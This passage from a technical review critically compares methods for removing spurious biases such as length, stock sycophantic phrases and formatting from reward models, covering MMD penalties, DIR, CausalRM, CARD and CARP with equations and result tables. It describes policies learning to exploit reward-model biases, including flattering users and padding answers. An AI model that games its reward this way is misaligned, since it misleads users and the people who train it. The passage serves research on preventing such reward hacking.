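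However, a correlation near zero doesn't mean that the model ignores length. ODIN chose correctly in 82.4% of the pairs whose preferred response was longer, but in only 45.4% of the pairs whose preferred response was shorter. (The standard model's rates were 86.8% and 39.3%.) Since annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, these rates imply that ODIN picked it about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard model. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it pools responses to different prompts. A model can favor the longer response to every prompt and still show no overall correlation if it gives lower scores to responses on prompts that call for long answers.

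### The part of a response that the attribute doesn't affect

Wang and colleagues start from a causal definition of invariance. As before, $Z$ is the spurious attribute and $T$ is the prompt and response together. $T^{Z,\perp}$ is the part of $T$ that $Z$ doesn't causally influence. If $Z$ is length, $T^{Z,\perp}$ would include whether the main claim is correct, but not the number of examples, since shortening the response could remove some. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ exactly when its score depends only on $T^{Z,\perp}$.

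Nobody can extract $T^{Z,\perp}$ directly, so the method enforces the independence condition instead. It sorts responses into bins by their value of $Z$ and penalizes differences between the bins. The measure of difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{u \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}[u(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim Q}[u(b)]\big)^2$$

This formula considers every function $u$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ and takes the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. If $\mathcal{F}$ contained only the function $u(a) = a$, MMD would be the squared difference in means. With a richer class, it also detects differences in spread and shape. For the usual choice of $\mathcal{F}$, the functions of norm at most 1 associated with a kernel $k$, there is a formula that needs no search:

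$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two scores are. For example, the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ is 1 for identical scores, 0.61 for scores one point apart and 0.14 for scores two points apart. MMD is therefore high when scores are more similar within a bin than between bins. The following table applies this kernel to two length bins with two equally likely scores each.

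| Scores of short responses | Scores of long responses | Difference in means | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, length has no linear correlation with the score, but MMD still detects that long responses receive more extreme scores.

With $M$ bins, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r), P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

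where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on the latent representation, but the loss they print applies it to the score. This matters for what the filter achieves. Matching the scores changes the representation only indirectly, through the gradient, and $h$ can continue to encode length as long as the head doesn't turn it into a difference between the score distributions.

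### Which distributions the penalty matches

The method has two variants. The *unconditional* variant pools preferred and rejected responses and matches the score distributions across bins. With two length bins, it compares all short responses with all long ones. The *conditional* variant compares short preferred responses with long preferred ones and, separately, short rejected responses with long rejected ones. Neither variant matches preferred responses against rejected ones or compares responses prompt by prompt.

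The choice matters because each variant can penalize a perfect reward model. In the sycophancy experiment, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred, correct response with 80% probability and in front of the rejected one otherwise. If a perfect model scores correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0, then 80% of the responses with the phrase would score 1, compared with 20% of those without it. The unconditional penalty would be 0.28 with the kernel above, even though the model ignores the phrase. The conditional penalty would be zero because all preferred responses score the same.

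The conditional variant reproduces the annotators' bias if they favor the attribute. Suppose they give longer responses a bonus. A short response then has to be better to win, so the short preferred responses are on average better than the long ones. To match the score distributions of the two groups, the reward model must give long responses a bonus too. Wang and colleagues' causal graph allows for this bias because the label depends directly on $Z$. The appropriate variant therefore depends on how the attribute came to correlate with preference, which preference data alone usually doesn't reveal.

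### Results of the MMD penalty

All of Wang and colleagues' experiments used Llama-3 8B and tested the policy after reinforcement learning.

The semi-synthetic sycophancy dataset had 1,727 examples. For each test prompt, the experimenters sampled 50 responses from the policy and counted the prompt as sycophantic if all 50 contained the phrase. By this measure, 92.67% of prompts were sycophantic with the standard reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty should do better here, given how the experimenters built the correlation.

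The measure exaggerates the improvement. If a policy used the phrase in 97% of its responses to every prompt, all 50 responses would contain it for only about 22% of prompts. The conditional result could therefore come from a policy that still uses the phrase almost always. The user in the prompts also suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a learned preference for a stock phrase, but not whether the policy would contradict a user who is wrong.

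**Length.** Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies on reward models with the conditional MMD penalty, varying the number of bins, the penalty's weight and the KL coefficient. They compared these with 56 policies trained on a standard reward model, most of them with a length penalty. At a given answer length, the policies trained with the MMD penalty generally won more comparisons. The comparison is fair because they also searched broadly over the baseline's settings. A larger MMD penalty weight made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, but they don't establish which weight makes it neutral rather than biased toward brevity.

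**Concepts.** The policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review involved a certain concept, such as food. The bias measure is positive if the policy leans toward "positive" when the concept appears, negative if it leans toward "negative", and zero if it leans neither way. The table shows results for three of the nine concepts, with accuracy measured on reviews that mention the concept.

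| Concept | Measure | Standard | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (Yelp) | Bias | 18.88 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| | Accuracy | 71.47% | 99.04% | 98.35% |
| Comedy (IMDB) | Bias | 20.09 | 7.99 | 12.41 |
| | Accuracy | 75.78% | 56.35% | 89.45% |
| Color (Amazon) | Bias | 15.48 | 2.45 | 3.93 |
| | Accuracy | 72.47% | 80.73% | 70.41% |

The conditional penalty reduced bias more than the unconditional penalty for all three, but it made the classifier much worse on IMDB film reviews. Across the three IMDB concepts, average accuracy on reviews mentioning the concept fell from 73.9% with the standard model to 57.6%, not far above guessing. A classifier that guesses has no concept bias, so the lower bias on IMDB isn't much of an achievement. The unconditional penalty raised average accuracy on the same reviews to 88.0%.

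The training data for the discrimination experiment were 35,567 examples with demographic terms from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The experimenters sorted them into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. They then asked the policy to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how strongly each demographic attribute affected the answer. The average effect was 0.121 with the standard reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

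Most of the improvement came from questions that suggested race and gender only through a person's name, but some effects increased despite the average improvement. The conditional penalty increased the effect of gender in these questions from 0.181 to 0.264, and both variants increased the effect of age from 0.007 to 0.018 when the questions stated it directly.

### DIR: hiding the attribute from a classifier

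*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes DIR, short for "Debiasing via Information optimization for RM". Let $X$ be a prompt with two responses, $\hat{Y}$ the preference that the reward model predicts, and $b$ a label for the attribute. The objective is

$$\max \;\; I(\hat{Y}; X) - \lambda\, I(\hat{Y}; b)$$

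DIR uses the *Barber-Agakov bound* for the information term it maximizes, the same kind of lower bound that InfoRM uses. In both methods, maximizing the bound amounts to minimizing the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

The other term needs an upper bound, because pushing down a lower bound would guarantee nothing. The reward model computes its prediction from the two responses' representations, together written $H$. Computation can't create information about $b$, so $I(\hat{Y}; b) \le I(H; b)$. DIR then bounds $I(H; b)$ with the *contrastive log-ratio upper bound* (CLUB):

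$$I_{\text{CLUB}}(H; b) = \mathbb{E}_{p(H,b)}\big[\log q(b \mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(H)\,p(b)}\big[\log q(b \mid H)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a small classifier that predicts the attribute label from the representations. The first average uses each pair's own label, and the second uses labels from randomly chosen pairs. If the classifier does much better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, the representations reveal the attribute.

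Suppose the two labels are equally common. For each example, the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.9, and that label is correct 90% of the time. The first average is $-0.33$ and the second is $-1.20$, so the bound is 0.88 nats. If the classifier's output captures all the information $H$ contains about the label, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. The bound is loose, but it drops to zero when the classifier can do no better than giving each label a probability of 0.5.

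A training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of preference pairs with attribute labels. For length, $b = 1$ if the preferred response is longer and $b = 0$ otherwise.
2. Run both responses through the backbone and subtract the rejected response's last hidden state from the preferred one's, which gives $\Delta h = h_w - h_l$.
3. Update the classifier so that it predicts $b$ from $\Delta h$ more accurately.
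4. Update the reward model to lower the preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the CLUB estimate.

(The published loss has a minus sign in front of the estimate, which would increase the information instead of reducing it. This is presumably a misprint.)

DIR acts on the representation because the gradient of its penalty goes through $\Delta h$ into the backbone and doesn't update the reward head. If $\Delta h$ carried no information about $b$, no head that works from score differences could recover which response was longer. The MMD penalty, by contrast, constrains only the score from the current head.

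The protection is weaker in practice because CLUB is a reliable upper bound only if $q$ closely approximates the true relation between representation and label. Since $q$ is a two-layer network, the backbone could learn to encode the attribute in a form that $q$ misses.

DIR's penalty can also miss a reliance on length because of how the label is chosen. Since $\Delta h$ is always the preferred response's representation minus the rejected one's, DIR in effect requires $\Delta h$ to look the same whether the longer or the shorter response won. This is a sensible way to remove a length bonus, as long as both kinds of pair are common. If the longer response always won, the label $b$ would never vary and the penalty would be zero, however heavily the reward model relied on length.

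### DIR's results by type of bias

The reward models in the experiments were trained from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. In the table, the ideal value for bold text and lists is 50%, because both versions have the same content.

| Bias | Measure | Standard model | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation of score with length | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Sycophancy | Accuracy when rejected responses contain the phrase | 79.7% | 86.2% |
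| Bold text | How often it beats the plain version | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Lists | How often they beat the plain version | 92.5% | 52.0% |

**Length.** DIR's weakest result for the reward model itself was on length. Length accounted for about 28% of the variance in the standard model's scores and 22% with DIR (both figures are squared correlations). Preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average (623 tokens including the prompt, compared with 707), so the length signal can't simply come from longer responses winning more often.

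Starting from the same model, the policy trained with DIR averaged 66.20% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 62.83% for the baseline, and its answers were shorter (679 tokens, down from 754). But most of the gain came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 32.64% to 55.86%. Without TriviaQA, the average gain would have been 0.9 points instead of 3.4. Training with several other reward models also brought TriviaQA accuracy to around 50%, so removing the length signal is unlikely to be the main reason for the jump. DIR also had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, although the judge was instructed to count conciseness as a merit.

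To test for sycophancy, the experimenters added "Yes, you are right." to one response in up to 80% of the training pairs. In the most contaminated setting, the phrase appeared in the preferred response 70% of the time. Adding the phrase to rejected responses in the test set lowered the standard model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%, while DIR's fell from 87.2% to 86.2%. InfoRM, which has no label for the phrase, fell from 86.4% to 84.0%. DIR beat InfoRM on the altered test set in eight of nine settings, but InfoRM was ahead on the unaltered set in four.

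**Formatting.** The experimenters added artificial pairs to 71,600 ordinary training pairs. In each artificial pair, a response with bold text or a list beat an identical response without it. These pairs made up about 2% of the data, yet the standard model learned to prefer the formatted version around 90% of the time. DIR almost completely removed this preference, as did deleting the biased examples and an earlier method for separating format from content.

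The argument for DIR over deletion is based on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Deletion lowered accuracy in all four categories, by 3.7 to 7.6 points, while DIR raised it by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three categories and lowered it by 5.3 in the other. However, deleting 2% of the data, all of it uninformative about quality, shouldn't lower accuracy that much. Unless the deletion also removed many genuine pairs, accuracy probably varies considerably between training runs, which would make DIR's gains less certain.

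DIR can handle several attributes by adding a classifier for each. With 40% of pairs contaminated, training against length and sycophancy together reduced both biases, but each by less than training against that bias alone. The correlation of score with length was 0.481 for the standard model, 0.424 with the length penalty and 0.445 with both penalties. On the altered sycophancy test, accuracy was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty and 84.4% with both, so adding the length penalty removed about two thirds of the gain. But overall accuracy on RM-Bench was highest with both penalties, at 69.96%, versus 68.44% with the length penalty alone and 67.25% for the standard model. Training against one attribute adds a modest amount of computing time, taking 67 minutes instead of 50.

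### DIR's objections to other methods

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticizes penalties on Pearson correlation, such as ODIN's, because they capture only linear relations. The criticism is mathematically correct, as the example with equal means and different spreads shows, but length may not be a good example of the problem. Chen and colleagues also measured rank correlations, which detect any relation that consistently rises or falls, and these were also near zero (0.006 and 0.008), although training had penalized only the Pearson correlation. All of these measures would miss a reward model that favored medium-length answers, but none of the DIR experiments introduced such a bias. DIR's own length label records only which response is longer, not by how much.

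Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty matches bins of the attribute. The criticism that MMD could collapse the scores of groups that really differ is, as stated, based on a misreading. It describes the penalty as matching preferred responses with rejected ones, which would work directly against the preference loss.

If long responses are in fact better, making their score distribution match that of short responses removes a legitimate difference. This may explain the conditional variant's poor accuracy on IMDB, though an unsuitable penalty weight could also be the cause. DIR has a similar problem. If the preferred response tends to win by a wider margin of quality when it is longer, $\Delta h$ can't encode that margin accurately without also carrying information about $b$.

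In one experiment, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.88% to 64.41% but reduced it on the easy pairs, where simple cues often suffice, from 88.93% to 74.85%. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped significantly. The experimenters couldn't directly compare DIR with the MMD penalty because Wang and colleagues hadn't released their code, so there is no evidence that DIR handles this trade-off better.

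InfoRM relies on general compression, so it can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias. Even so, it recovered about two thirds of DIR's gain on the altered sycophancy test in the most contaminated setting. The limitation is clearer in the length experiments, where InfoRM's policy averaged 62.80% on the nine benchmarks, no better than the baseline.

### Someone has to name and measure the attribute

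All these methods need a value of the attribute for every training response. Length and bold text are easy to measure. Both sycophancy experiments used a single fixed phrase, which made sycophancy just as easy to label. Real flattery can be a compliment, a soft concession or the omission of an awkward fact, so someone would have to label thousands of responses for it. If the labelers missed some flattery, those responses would be marked as having none, and the penalty would leave part of the signal in place.

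Labels for demographic attributes can be crude. Wang and colleagues sorted text by keywords that included "old", "white" and "native", which all have common uses unrelated to people. *GUARD*, which uses adversarial training to reduce the information that reward scores carry about sensitive categories, also needs those categories to be named in advance.

Another difficulty is that developers list the attributes before reinforcement learning, and the policy may then learn to exploit one that isn't on the list. For example, a penalty on length doesn't discourage a confident tone, except where the two are correlated. Developers can add the new attribute and retrain, but only after they notice the problem in the policy's answers.

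## Can training separate causal from non-causal factors without naming the bias?

Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to work without attribute labels, because developers can't penalize a bias they haven't thought of. It splits the representation into two parts during training and lets the reward head read only one. In experiments, this made reward models more accurate and less sensitive to length. But the objective separates what predicts the annotators' choices from what doesn't, and a spurious signal can predict those choices well. Other methods add information that preference pairs lack, such as attribute labels, the intent of the prompt or the annotators' reasons.

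### Two latents and three heads

InfoRM draws one random vector from a Gaussian distribution for each response. CausalRM draws two, called *latents*, from distributions that linear layers compute from $h$. The causal latent $z^c$ has 128 dimensions and is meant to hold the reasons for a preference. The non-causal latent $z^{nc}$ has 512 dimensions and is meant to hold everything else. Three linear heads read these latents:

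- The reward head reads $z^c$ alone and outputs the score. (After training, it uses the mean of $z^c$ instead of a random draw.)
- The reconstruction head reads both latents and estimates $h$.
- The adversary reads $z^{nc}$ alone and predicts which response the annotator preferred.

The additions are cheap. On mathematics data, CausalRM took 6.5 hours to train and a standard reward model took 6.2.

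### The minimax objective

Write $\omega$ for the adversary's weights and $\theta$ for all the others, including the backbone's. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\omega}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{nc}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{nc} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Purpose |
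|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ | Bradley-Terry loss of the reward head | 1 | Makes $z^c$ predict preferences |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c}$ | KL penalty on $z^c$, as in InfoRM | 0.001 | Removes information that doesn't help the prediction |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ | Squared distance between $h$ and its reconstruction | 0.001 | Stops the latents from discarding most of $h$ |
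| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{nc}$ | KL penalty on $z^{nc}$ | 0.001 | Stops $z^{nc}$ from growing without limit |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | Bradley-Terry loss of the adversary | 0.05 | Drives preference information out of $z^{nc}$ |

The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximizing over $\omega$ makes the adversary as accurate as possible, while minimizing over $\theta$ makes $z^{nc}$ as useless to it as possible.

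*Gradient reversal* trains the adversary to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$ and the encoder to remove that information, all in one backward pass. A layer between $z^{nc}$ and the adversary copies its input in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-1$ in the backward pass. Suppose one dimension of $z^{nc}$ is higher by 1 for the preferred response, and the adversary gives that dimension a weight of 2. The adversary then assigns the correct preference a probability of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The ordinary gradient, of size 0.24, would widen the difference and make the prediction more confident, but the reversed gradient narrows it. Once $z^{nc}$ contains no information about the preference, the adversary can do no better than chance.

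### Where a predictive bias ends up

If annotators favor long responses, length predicts their choices. The adversary then pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, and the reconstruction loss rises unless length is encoded in $z^c$, the only other place for it. The preference loss also favors encoding length there. In theory, the objective therefore moves a predictive bias into the latent that is supposed to exclude it. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this problem, which is inferred from their objective and not from experiments.

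A small example makes the argument exact. Let quality $u$ and length $v$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, let $h$ encode both, and let annotators choose according to $u + 0.5v$. Training could settle on

$$z^c = u + 0.5v, \qquad z^{nc} = v - 0.5u$$

This solution satisfies the objective very well:

- The preference loss is as low as it can be, because $z^c$ is exactly what the annotators' choices depend on.
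- The adversary can only guess, because the two latents have a covariance of $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, which for Gaussian variables means that they are independent.
- The reconstruction is perfect, since $u = (z^c - 0.5z^{nc})/1.25$ and $v = (z^{nc} + 0.5z^c)/1.25$.

The score still rises by 0.5 for each unit of length. The intended solution, $z^c = u$ and $z^{nc} = v$, does worse on two terms, because the reward head predicts less accurately and the adversary can predict something. The bad solution also satisfies Yang and colleagues' invariance condition, which is that the score should be independent of $z^{nc}$.

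Several parts of the objective could weaken this effect, though none of them distinguishes length from quality. The KL penalty removes length from $z^c$ if other features already make it redundant. But by the bottleneck condition given earlier, a weight of 0.001 lets through any independent feature that annotators favor more than 51.6% of the time. The reconstruction term also has a low weight, so the model could drop length from both latents despite the added reconstruction error. Training also updates the backbone, which could make $h$ easier to reconstruct by removing length from it.

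The objective works better if length is correlated with quality but doesn't influence annotators' choices. Suppose annotators choose by quality $u$ alone, and length $v$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $u$. The best solution is then $z^c = u$ and $z^{nc} = v - 0.5u$, so the score doesn't reward length for its own sake. But as with InfoRM, length can still affect the score if the model's estimate of quality is noisy.

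### What the ablations settle

Yang and colleagues removed one part of CausalRM at a time and measured pairwise accuracy, which the table gives as percentages. For dialogue, they used the test in which the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" appears mostly with preferred responses in training.

| Version | Math, in distribution | Math, other datasets | Phrase test, in distribution | Phrase test, other datasets |
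|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| One latent instead of two | 66.1 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| No reconstruction | 68.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| No adversary | 67.0 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| No KL penalty on $z^c$ | 67.3 | 81.1 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| No KL penalty on $z^{nc}$ | 64.0 | 81.6 | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| No KL penalty on either | 60.4 | 74.6 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length and calculated how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for the full model and 0.13 without the adversary. This is the best evidence against the worry about length, because if the adversary mainly pushed length into $z^c$, removing the adversary should have reduced the variation.

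However, the mathematics labels come from checking whether a solution is correct, so length can correlate with the preference but can't be the reason for it. This is the favorable case described above. The result also doesn't show where information about length ended up. It could be in $z^{nc}$, in neither latent, or in $z^c$ with little weight from the reward head. A classifier trained to predict length from each latent would help settle this, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

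The phrase test is a harder case because the phrase strongly predicts the label whatever the quality of the response. The full model lost little accuracy there, which the objective alone doesn't explain. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in distribution, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary mathematics data by 3.1 points. Yang and colleagues don't report the ablated models' accuracy on dialogue data without the phrase, so the drop may have little to do with the phrase.

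The gain attributed to having two latents instead of one may come partly from weaker compression. The single-latent model's accuracies are identical to those of the InfoRM baseline, which used a KL weight of 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's. When Yang and colleagues raised CausalRM's weight to 0.01, its accuracy declined.

Without either KL penalty, accuracy on the phrase test fell below 50%, worse than guessing. Unstable training is a more likely cause than a spurious signal. The backbone can raise the adversary's loss by making $z^{nc}$ very large in a direction the adversary currently gets wrong. The KL penalty on $z^{nc}$ limits this.

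Yang and colleagues also tested whether the score depends on correctness by changing only the final answer in correct mathematics solutions to a wrong one. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. Changing a wrong final answer to the correct one raised CausalRM's score in 86.6% of cases and the standard model's in 63.7%. This is good evidence that $z^c$ captures whether the final answer is right, but it doesn't show that the score is independent of length, because a score can depend on both.

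### Why data alone may not separate the factors

A hidden variable is *identifiable* if the observed data determine it, up to changes that lose no information, such as rescaling. In the example with $u$ and $v$, quality isn't identifiable from the annotators' choices, because they would choose the same way if $u + 0.5v$ were the true standard.

The problem is worse without preference labels. If $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians, so are $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, and a decoder can reconstruct $h$ equally well from either pair. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* explains that infinitely many such mixtures can fit the data even when the true variables are independent.

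Variation across settings can supply the missing information, but InfoRM doesn't use it. In the example, if one group of annotators favored length and another disliked it, only the weight on $u$ would be the same for both groups.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. They assume several environments that differ only in how the spurious factors behave, and a reward that depends only on the causal factors in every environment. If the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them and retains what is needed to predict the reward, it contains exactly the information in the causal factors. (The variation has to be rich enough, a condition discussed below.)

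This is a real result, but it doesn't apply to CausalRM as trained, because the training data has no environment labels and no term in the objective makes $z^c$ independent of the environment. The theorem also assumes that observed preferences don't depend on spurious factors, which rules out the difficult case where annotators reward length directly.

### A guarantee that uses the attribute

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* introduces CARD (CAusal Reward Disentanglement), which takes the missing information from a known attribute $Z$, such as length or the presence of a phrase. CARD therefore requires naming the bias, but unlike the penalties in the previous section, it provably separates causal from non-causal factors under certain conditions.

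The theory assumes that hidden variables generate the text:

$$T = g(z^c, z^{nc})$$

Here $T$ is again the prompt and response, and $g$ is invertible, so the text and the hidden variables determine each other. Of the hidden variables, only those in $z^{nc}$ depend on $Z$. The causal factors $z^c$ may influence the spurious factors $z^{nc}$ (a complex argument may need more words), but not the other way round.

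The main condition, *sufficient variability*, is that every event that depends on the spurious variables has different probabilities for at least two values of $Z$. By the theorem, if a model of this form fits the data and its $\hat{z}^c$ is independent of $Z$, then $\hat{z}^c$ contains exactly the information in the true $z^c$.

The proof is by contradiction. If $\hat{z}^c$ is independent of $Z$, every event defined on $\hat{z}^c$ is equally likely at all values of $Z$. But if $\hat{z}^c$ depended on a spurious variable, at least one of these events would too, and by assumption its probability would change with $Z$.

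The condition is stricter than the paper suggests when it describes its assumptions as mild and says that two values of $Z$ can be enough. Suppose a spurious variable is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for short responses and 1 for long ones. Its distance from 0.5 then has the same distribution for both groups. A representation could include this distance, which carries some information about the spurious variable, and still be independent of $Z$. So even a simple shift in mean between two groups violates the condition.

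The guarantee also covers only independence from the attribute. If informative answers tend to be longer, CARD discards informativeness along with length, much as the MMD penalty can.

A second theorem replaces the known attribute with several annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and that the annotators differ enough in what they value. The variables that all of them use can then be identified from the data. For example, if one annotator relies on variables 1 to 4 and another on variables 3 to 5, they share 3 and 4.

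The shared variables are the right ones only if every annotator uses every good reason and no spurious variable influences all the annotators. The paper acknowledges that a bias common to all annotators would look the same as a genuine reason. This seriously limits the method's use against flattery or length, which may well sway most people. The paper reports no experiments with this version.

### How CARD is trained and how well it works

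CARD separates the variables before it uses any preference labels. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses text into random latents and reconstructs the text from them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T \mid \hat{z})\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\hat{z} \mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat{z} \mid Z)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat{z}^c, Z)$$

where $\hat{z}$ stands for both latents together. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the latents close to a prior in which only the spurious part may change with the attribute. This is how CARD determines which latent is which. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence of any shape and approaches zero when $\hat{z}^c$ and $Z$ are independent. In theory the first two terms are enough, but the experimenters found that HSIC helps when data is limited.

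The encoder is built on BERT and the decoder on GPT-2, both small, old language models. After the autoencoder is trained, a separate network learns to predict preferences from $\hat{z}^c$ alone.

The experimenters used synthetic data, where the true variables are known, with 20,000 samples for each of an attribute's two values. They predicted the true $z^c$ from the learned $\hat{z}^c$ and vice versa, explaining 83% of the variance on average. This is a close match, but $\hat{z}^c$ could still contain some spurious information.

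The sycophancy experiment used questions in which the user suggests an answer. In training, "Yes, you are right." began 80% of the preferred responses to users who were right and 20% of the rejected responses to users who were wrong. The experimenters varied this pattern at test time. The concept experiment used shoe reviews in which, during training, positive reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The test sets gradually reversed this. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst test set.

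| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Standard model on BERT representations | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| MMD penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD is clearly less affected by the spurious signal than the other trained models, though an accuracy of 0.60 is low for telling positive reviews from negative ones. In an ablation on the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on both latents scored 0.55, which suggests that most of the improvement over 0.31 came from replacing BERT's representation with the autoencoder's, and only part from discarding the spurious latent $\hat{z}^{nc}$. Discarding $\hat{z}^{nc}$ had a much larger effect on the measured bias toward the concepts, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The paper doesn't train a policy against any of these models.

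### Using the prompt as evidence

A good answer usually reflects what the prompt asks for, while a habit such as padding can appear in answers to any prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use this difference as a training signal. Their method, CARP, measures how well one can reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer:

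1. Collect about 20,000 prompts with four responses each, one from the original dataset and three from different language models.
2. Pass each response through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. CARP keeps the 192 strongest features.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's representation in Llama-3-8B from these features.
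4. Freeze the decoder and use its squared error $e$ as a measure of how poorly a response reflects its prompt.

Using several responses per prompt helps because they share the prompt's intent but differ in style. Lu and colleagues assume that a response's representation is the sum of an intent part and a style part. They prove a bound showing that if the style part is independent of the prompt and averages to zero, a decoder with enough data learns mostly from the intent part. The bound weakens the more often style changes which features are among the strongest.

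The error then enters the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k\,(e_w - e_l)\big)$$

Suppose the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one. The standard loss gives this pair an update proportional to $1 - \sigma(1) = 0.27$. Under the new loss, this factor rises to 0.50 if the preferred response also fits the prompt better, so that $k(e_w - e_l) = -1$, and falls to 0.12 if it fits worse by the same amount. With a sufficiently flexible model, the score that minimizes the new loss is the standard score minus $k\,e$. The reward model learns this correction during training, so it doesn't need the decoder afterward.

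At the published settings, this correction is very large. For the larger of two reward models, $k$ is 64,000, so an error difference of 0.0001 shifts the gap by 6.4 points. If the published numbers use consistent units, many pairs in which the preferred response fits the prompt worse have almost no effect on training. A threshold switches the correction off for the about 7% of pairs whose difference exceeds 0.005.

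The decoder seems to ignore some stylistic changes. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 preferred responses to make them longer or more sycophantic. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases, compared with 79.3% for a decoder trained on one response per prompt. But the preferred response had a lower error than the rejected one in only 48.7% of pairs. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error complements human labels. It also means that the error is almost no help in judging which of two ordinary answers is better.

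The effect on the reward models was mixed:

- **General accuracy.** On RewardBench, overall accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83% with the 9-billion-parameter model and from 72.46% to 74.54% with the 2-billion one. An earlier method based on data augmentation scored 85.93% and 75.51%. Lu and colleagues report the value of $k$ that performed best, which may flatter CARP.
- **Length.** When the 9-billion-parameter model compared longer and shorter rewrites of the same answer, the standard version chose the longer one in only 24.6% of cases. With CARP the figure was 48.0%, close to neutral.
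- **Relevance.** CARP preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the standard model.
- **Choosing the best of eight responses.** The win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 40.99%. After a correction for length it rose from 48.31% to 49.94%.

CARP lowered accuracy on safety prompts, from 83.24% to 79.05% with the smaller model and from 89.73% to 88.24% with the larger one. Lu and colleagues explain that a good response to a harmful request departs from the prompt's intent. They also warn that the error may favor answers that are on topic but wrong.

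Flattery is another likely weakness, because it often violates the assumption that style is independent of the prompt. An answer that repeats the user's mistaken opinion contains a lot of information about the prompt, so its error could be low. The rewriting test doesn't rule this out, since it added flattery to existing answers without changing their conclusions to match the user's view. A policy might also learn to lower the error by restating the question.

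### Using the annotator's reasons

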